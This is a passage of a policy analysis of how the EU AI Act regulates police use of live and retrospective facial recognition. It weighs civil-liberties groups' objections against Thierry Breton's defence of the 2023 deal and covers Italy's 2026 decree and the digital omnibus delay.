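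The rules on live use changed less. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) reported a new double check by prosecutor and judge, but the June draft had already divided authorisations between them. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) noted that the deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, did not explain how the division would work. It also cited a report in the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore that the procedure was the same as in the earlier proposal, with the prosecutor authorising use.

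That leaves a legal doubt, because a prosecutor represents one side in a trial. Il Post pointed out that judges grant authorisations of this kind in other areas of Italian criminal procedure. In a 2021 Estonian case, the Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to approve police access to phone records. The case did not concern cameras, and Italy can argue that the AI Act accepts any "judicial authority", which in Italy includes prosecutors. But live RBI intrudes on far more people than a search of one person's phone records, so the same objection has some force here.

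The rules took effect on 30 September 2026, according to Zazoom's *Da oggi la Polizia può usare le telecamere IA* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site Fanpage. The next day, McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (2026) described Italy's deployment as part of a flurry of activity over live facial recognition in Europe.

### The digital omnibus and retrospective searches

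The duties on retrospective RBI take effect later than the ban. The Act originally applied them from 2 August 2026, together with its other rules for this group of high-risk systems. The digital omnibus, as the Commission proposed it in November 2025, postpones that group to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The delay covers Article 26, which contains the 48-hour authorisation rule and the ban on untargeted searches of recordings, as well as the requirement that two people check a match.

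The proposal leaves the ban on live use and its exceptions in force. During the delay, police who search recorded footage must still follow national law and the EU's data protection rules for law enforcement, including the strict necessity test. The AI Act does not yet require them to seek authorisation.

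## The civil-liberties objections and how Breton's defence meets them

Breton is not known to have replied point by point to the civil-liberties groups that criticised the deal on live facial recognition, but a few sentences in his statements of June and December 2023 are relevant to their objections. More detailed answers come from the Act, other politicians and sometimes the critics' own reading of the text.

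### Scanning everyone to find one person

In June 2023 Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, wrote that to look for even a single person, police would have to apply facial surveillance to everyone, "which is exactly what mass surveillance is". Lazaro Cabrera (2024), in *Pt. 2*, an explainer for the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy & Technology, found the same problem in the final law. The Act lets police use live remote biometric identification (RBI) only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, but the software has to scan every face to find that person.

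Breton's only direct answer was his December statement that "we do not want any mass surveillance in Europe", and he gave no argument for it. If he still meant what he had written in June about "systematic" use, he could have replied that a search lasting a few hours at one station is not mass surveillance, because it ends. The Act supports that reply by limiting each search in time and place. But the European Commission's online copy of *Recital 32*, which explains the Act's ban, calls live RBI "particularly intrusive" partly because it may affect the private life of "a large part of the population". That concern remains even when a judge approves the search, because approval does not change how many people the cameras scan.

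Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, gave a fuller answer in 2021, after 40 members of the Parliament asked for a ban on indiscriminate biometric surveillance. According to Patrick Breyer's *AI proposal*, she defended the technology by citing the need to search for missing children and criminal suspects. That is a reason to think the scan is worthwhile, but it doesn't address the objection's factual premise.

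Much of the disagreement is about the word "targeted". In May 2024, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, published a guide for campaigners called *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*. It defines such surveillance as using biometric data to watch people in an "untargeted or arbitrarily-targeted way". A search for a named robber targets only the robber, but it also scans everybody else in the station. According to the guide, Italy's data protection authority thinks facial recognition in public spaces can never be targeted. The critics are right about what the cameras do, and Breton's denial holds only under a narrower definition of mass surveillance, which he never gave.

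The scan matters more if it often leads officers to the wrong person. Suppose 50,000 people walk past the cameras while police look for one suspect, and the software wrongly matches 0.1% of innocent passers-by. Officers would receive about 50 false alerts (50,000 × 0.001). If the suspect also walks past and the software recognises him, only one of about 51 alerts, or 2%, is correct. If he doesn't walk past, all 50 are wrong.

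The software in this example correctly clears 99.9% of innocent people, but 98% of its alerts are wrong, so both sides can quote true figures that seem to contradict each other. Breyer cited false alarm rates "as high as 99%", and EDRi's guide puts the accuracy of London's pilots at about 19%. Such figures usually describe the share of alerts that are wrong or right, which depends heavily on how rare wanted people are in the crowd.

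Two of the Act's safeguards considerably reduce the harm from false matches, though everyone is still scanned. If the two officers who check each match dismissed nine in ten of the false alerts, they would stop five innocent people instead of 50. Searching for only one person also limits false alerts. With 100 faces on the watchlist and the same 0.1% risk for each comparison, nearly one passer-by in ten, or roughly 4,800 people, would set off an alert. A real operator would make the software stricter long before that, but would then miss more suspects.

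Patrick Breyer later went further in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*. He noted that over 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for the offences in the Act, and concluded that governments could put any public space under permanent live surveillance. But EDRi argues in its guide that police may not run a system in a city centre just in case a suspect turns up, and need very strong grounds to believe that the person is in the area. EDRi's reading fits the Act's limits on time and place better. Breyer's forecast would come true only if courts approved one search after another without enforcing those limits, which is possible, since the Act does not cap the number of approvals.

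The day after the deal, Common Dreams (2023) quoted Amnesty International adviser Mher Hakobyan as saying that research in New York, Hyderabad, the Occupied Palestinian Territories and elsewhere showed that "no safeguards can prevent the human rights harms that facial recognition inflicts". None of those places had the AI Act's conditions, so the research cannot show that those conditions would fail. Hakobyan's conclusion is stronger if being scanned is itself the harm, because no procedure can remove that.

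### Setting conditions for a banned practice

EDRi also led the complaint that the Act makes live facial recognition respectable. In EDRi's *EU AI Act* (9 December 2023), its adviser Ella Jakubowska said that the EU had for the first time taken "steps to legalise live public facial recognition across the bloc". Before the final votes, Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of civil-society groups that had campaigned for a full ban, similarly argued in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* that the law would set conditions for using these systems instead of banning most of the dangerous practices. Breyer had predicted that governments would use the exceptions as "instruction manuals".

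Breton described the same provisions as a ban with "a small number of well-defined exemptions and safeguards". He has the stronger legal argument. The exceptions depend on a national law, and even EDRi's guide calls the default ban a win. The older EU directive on police data did not expressly prohibit police from processing biometric data, although EDRi knew of no data protection authority that had approved live use.

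States can also ban live facial recognition outright. Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* reported that the Commission reminded governments they could adopt stricter rules when they approved the text in February 2024. Before the governments adopted the Act, Austria called the exceptions "too far-reaching" in a statement to them, and a German parliamentary hearing explored a full national ban.

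Breton's defenders can cite the requirement for a national law as a safeguard, but such a law would also make live RBI lawful in some countries. Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas, in Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), point out that many countries, including Italy and the Netherlands, had only copied the police data directive's general wording on biometric data into national law. The European Data Protection Board considers this too imprecise to serve as a legal basis, so police there arguably could not use live RBI at all. Giannini and Tas think a national law under the AI Act would supply the missing basis.

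The political effect is harder to measure. Governments that wanted live facial recognition in 2020 had to justify it themselves. They can now copy a list of purposes that the EU has accepted, as Italy did in 2026 when it adopted all three exceptions. However, Italy had pushed for wider police powers in 2023, and without the Act it might have legislated with fewer limits. The Act restricts police more than having no EU law would, but EDRi and Reclaim Your Face care about how it compares with the Parliament's full ban, which would have given police no route to live RBI.

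The exceptions also weaken one of the Commission's reasons for an EU rule. Bits of Freedom's *The European Commission does not sufficiently understand the need for a better* (2022) describes a letter in which the Commission told the Dutch Senate that it wanted the same rules for police throughout the Union, because national laws on biometric data differed. The final Act sets a common upper limit, and each country chooses its own rules within it. FPF expects practice to differ significantly between countries.

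### Gaps in the exceptions and safeguards

Breton called the exceptions well defined. Giannini and Tas dispute this for the list of serious crimes, because none of the 16 offences has a common European definition. In 2024 some countries defined rape by the absence of consent, but France and others did not. Italy had not written the crimes of the International Criminal Court into its criminal law, so it did not punish them as such and they could not meet the Act's four-year threshold. These differences make the list uneven, but they can narrow police powers, as in Italy, as well as widen them.

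Lazaro Cabrera worried that the exception for suspects did not require an objective, verifiable link to an ongoing investigation. Another part of the Act largely resolves this concern by allowing a court to approve a search only on objective evidence or clear indications that it is necessary. "Well defined" fairly describes the purposes for which police may look for a suspect, but it fits the "foreseeable" terrorist attack much less well. In its guide, EDRi advises campaigners to get national parliaments to delete that wording because it allows speculative use.

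Douwe Korff, a professor of international law at London Metropolitan University, analysed the supervision of live searches in early 2024. According to Biometric Update, his main complaint was that although police must notify the data protection and market surveillance authorities of each use, the Act does not require them to do so when they apply for authorisation. The notice may arrive after the search has ended, and it may leave out sensitive operational data. Korff concluded that this "does not appear to be a very effective form of oversight".

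In an ordinary search, the best reply is that the judge controls the police beforehand and the two authorities only review the case later. That reply fails in an emergency, when officers have 24 hours to ask for approval. They could scan a station for four hours and leave before anyone outside the police knew, and deleting the data after a refusal would not undo the check on the travellers. Some delay is unavoidable if the exception is to help a kidnapped child, but notifying the authorities immediately would have taken the police very little effort, and Korff is right that the Act should have required it.

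In urgent cases, the Act lets police postpone only the registration of the system, as Lazaro Cabrera's comparison of the rules correctly states. EDRi's guide is wrong to say that they may also skip the fundamental rights impact assessment. EDRi also warns that in some countries a police body can grant administrative authorisation. For live searches, the Act requires the authority to be independent, which should rule this out, although a court will have to decide how much independence is enough.

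Korff found another possible gap in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes for developing and testing new AI. He argued that authorities might test live RBI there under real-world conditions without an impact assessment or registration, and might then use it in an emergency. Breton's December statement listed sandboxes and real-world testing among the deal's tools for innovation, with "the necessary safeguards" for the tests, but did not mention police systems. The risk is plausible, though nobody has yet shown it in practice. EDRi's guide treats it as a question for further research and notes that police would still have to consult their data protection authority.

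National security is a wider gap. Lazaro Cabrera warned that police looking for a terrorism suspect at a large event could avoid the restrictions simply by citing national security. She answered the governments by citing rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. Those cases concerned data that states made telecoms companies keep or hand over, so they may support her argument less when the state runs the cameras itself. In November 2024 Hojsík, Ódor and colleagues (2024) asked the Commission in *Clarification of Article 5 of the Artificial Intelligence Act* how it would prevent the use of national security claims to circumvent the safeguards, particularly around schools. Svenja Hahn was among the 17 members of the Parliament who signed. Breton had left the Commission by then, and his 2023 statements do not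 answer the question.

### Recorded footage and the text of 22 December

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, argued in 2022 that banning only live use was not enough. With retrospective RBI, police can search months or years of recordings to learn where someone went and whom they met, which endangers whistle-blowers and journalists' sources. Lazaro Cabrera added that police could film a protest and delay the comparison so that the looser rules apply. Demonstrators who expect this may stay away, as they might if police used live recognition.

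Breton did not address retrospective RBI in either statement. The Commission's letter to the Dutch Senate limited the ban to live use by police. There is a reasonable case for treating live and retrospective use somewhat differently, because officers who search recordings usually have time to check a match before they stop anyone. But checking guards only against errors, so it does not protect a journalist whom the software identifies correctly.

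The rules on recordings also became looser after the political deal. The European Parliament's December 2023 press release on the agreement, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, said that police would use retrospective RBI only to search for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime. EDRi reported the same limit on 9 December and warned that nobody had yet defined "serious". The negotiators had left technical details for later meetings, and the Council drafted the full legal text by 22 December.

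Hahn, the German liberal, called that text an "attack on civil rights" in January 2024. According to Biometric Update's *EU lawmaker*, drawing on Politico's reporting, she said it let police use retrospective facial recognition without court approval, contrary to the December deal. Reclaim Your Face complained that governments, reportedly led by France, had made the Parliament drop the restriction to serious crimes. Spain's negotiators had promised that nothing substantive would change after 8 December.

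The final Act clearly dropped the serious-crime limit on searching recordings, since it sets no list of offences or minimum sentence. Breyer warned that police could now use the technology against homeless people for trespassing or against graffiti sprayers. The drafters could have supplied the missing definition of "serious" but removed the condition instead.

Hahn's point about courts is only partly right. The Parliament's press release mentioned prior judicial authorisation in a passage on RBI in public spaces generally and covered recordings in a separate sentence, so it is unclear whether the negotiators had promised a court's approval for both. The final Act requires authorisation to search recordings for a known suspect, though not necessarily from a court, and Giannini and Tas note that police can apply late without showing urgency. Because initial identifications are exempt, police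 could identify Breyer's graffiti sprayer without authorisation.

Breton's defence meets this objection least well. His phrase "small number of well-defined exemptions" referred to live facial recognition, and he wrote it two weeks before the text that Hahn criticised. When he praised the finished law in March 2024 as a balanced compromise, the limit on retrospective searches had gone, and he did not mention its removal. The remaining protections, such as the ban on untargeted searches, do not stop police from routinely using retrospective searches for minor crimes.

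### The case that the ban was too strict

Others worried that the law would ban too much. In the Parliament's debate of June 2023, the Dutch EPP member Jeroen Lenaers called the Commission's original proposal "very balanced" and asked for a realistic approach with targeted exceptions, according to Agence Europe. Eucrim, a European criminal law journal, recorded police concerns that one law would cover AI in every field, and some member states wanted a separate act for law enforcement. The legal scholar Gikay also argued against a complete ban in *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use*.

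The case for the exceptions is strongest when a search cannot wait. A total ban would stop police from using live facial recognition to find an abducted child, even if they had her photograph, knew which station the kidnapper was heading for and could get a judge's approval. Supporters of a total ban must either accept that or believe that officers with photographs would do just as well. Breyer replied that live biometric surveillance had never prevented a terrorist attack. That is hard to verify, because police may keep a foiled attack secret, and it proves little about a technology that police in the EU had seldom been free to use.

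Breton's words answer those who wanted more room for police better than they answer the civil-liberties groups. He accepted that AI could support law enforcement, and the deal let states keep live RBI for the emergencies that the EPP had described. Agence Europe judged that the Council seemed to have the upper hand on the last day, when it got the Parliament to abandon the full ban. Police can still complain that a live search requires far more paperwork than it would have under the EPP's amendments. But those who asked for more room needed to show what the extra offences and looser procedures would achieve, and examples of emergencies do not show that.

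### How the Parliament's negotiators defended the deal

Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache had to explain why they had accepted exceptions that their own chamber had rejected. Benifei had more to explain because, before the deal, he had co-hosted an event in the Parliament that ended, as Patrick Breyer reported, with several commitments not to accept an agreement without a ban on biometric mass surveillance. Reclaim Your Face recalled that the lead negotiators afterwards assured their colleagues that they had ruled out such surveillance. Like Breton's denial, that assurance is true only if scanning a crowd for one person does not count as mass surveillance.

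Benifei's other defence was about what the Parliament could get. When its committees approved the text in February 2024, he said that "we worked for the best possible result" in long and difficult negotiations, according to Eunews (2024). Good evidence supports part of this defence. EDRi, a critic of the deal, acknowledged that the exceptions for live use were narrower than governments had wanted, and the final list of offences was shorter than the Council's proposal in the last trilogue. The defence is weaker for recorded footage, where the negotiators gave up a limit that the Parliament had already announced.

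Tudorache's position had changed more than once. Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public* described his support for a ban in 2022 as a U-turn, because he had opposed one earlier that year. In the June 2023 debate he told the Parliament, "We do not want mass surveillance or facial recognition throughout the EU." Six months later, Breton defended a deal that allowed some facial recognition. He made almost the same promise about mass surveillance but left out facial recognition.

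Breton had less to explain than Benifei, since he had supported a ban with exceptions all along. But he also made a stronger claim, that the deal struck the right balance between policing and fundamental rights. Benifei could defend the deal as the best the Parliament could get from the governments, even if he still thought the exceptions too broad. Breton's claim required reasons why police should have these powers and no others, and he did not give them.
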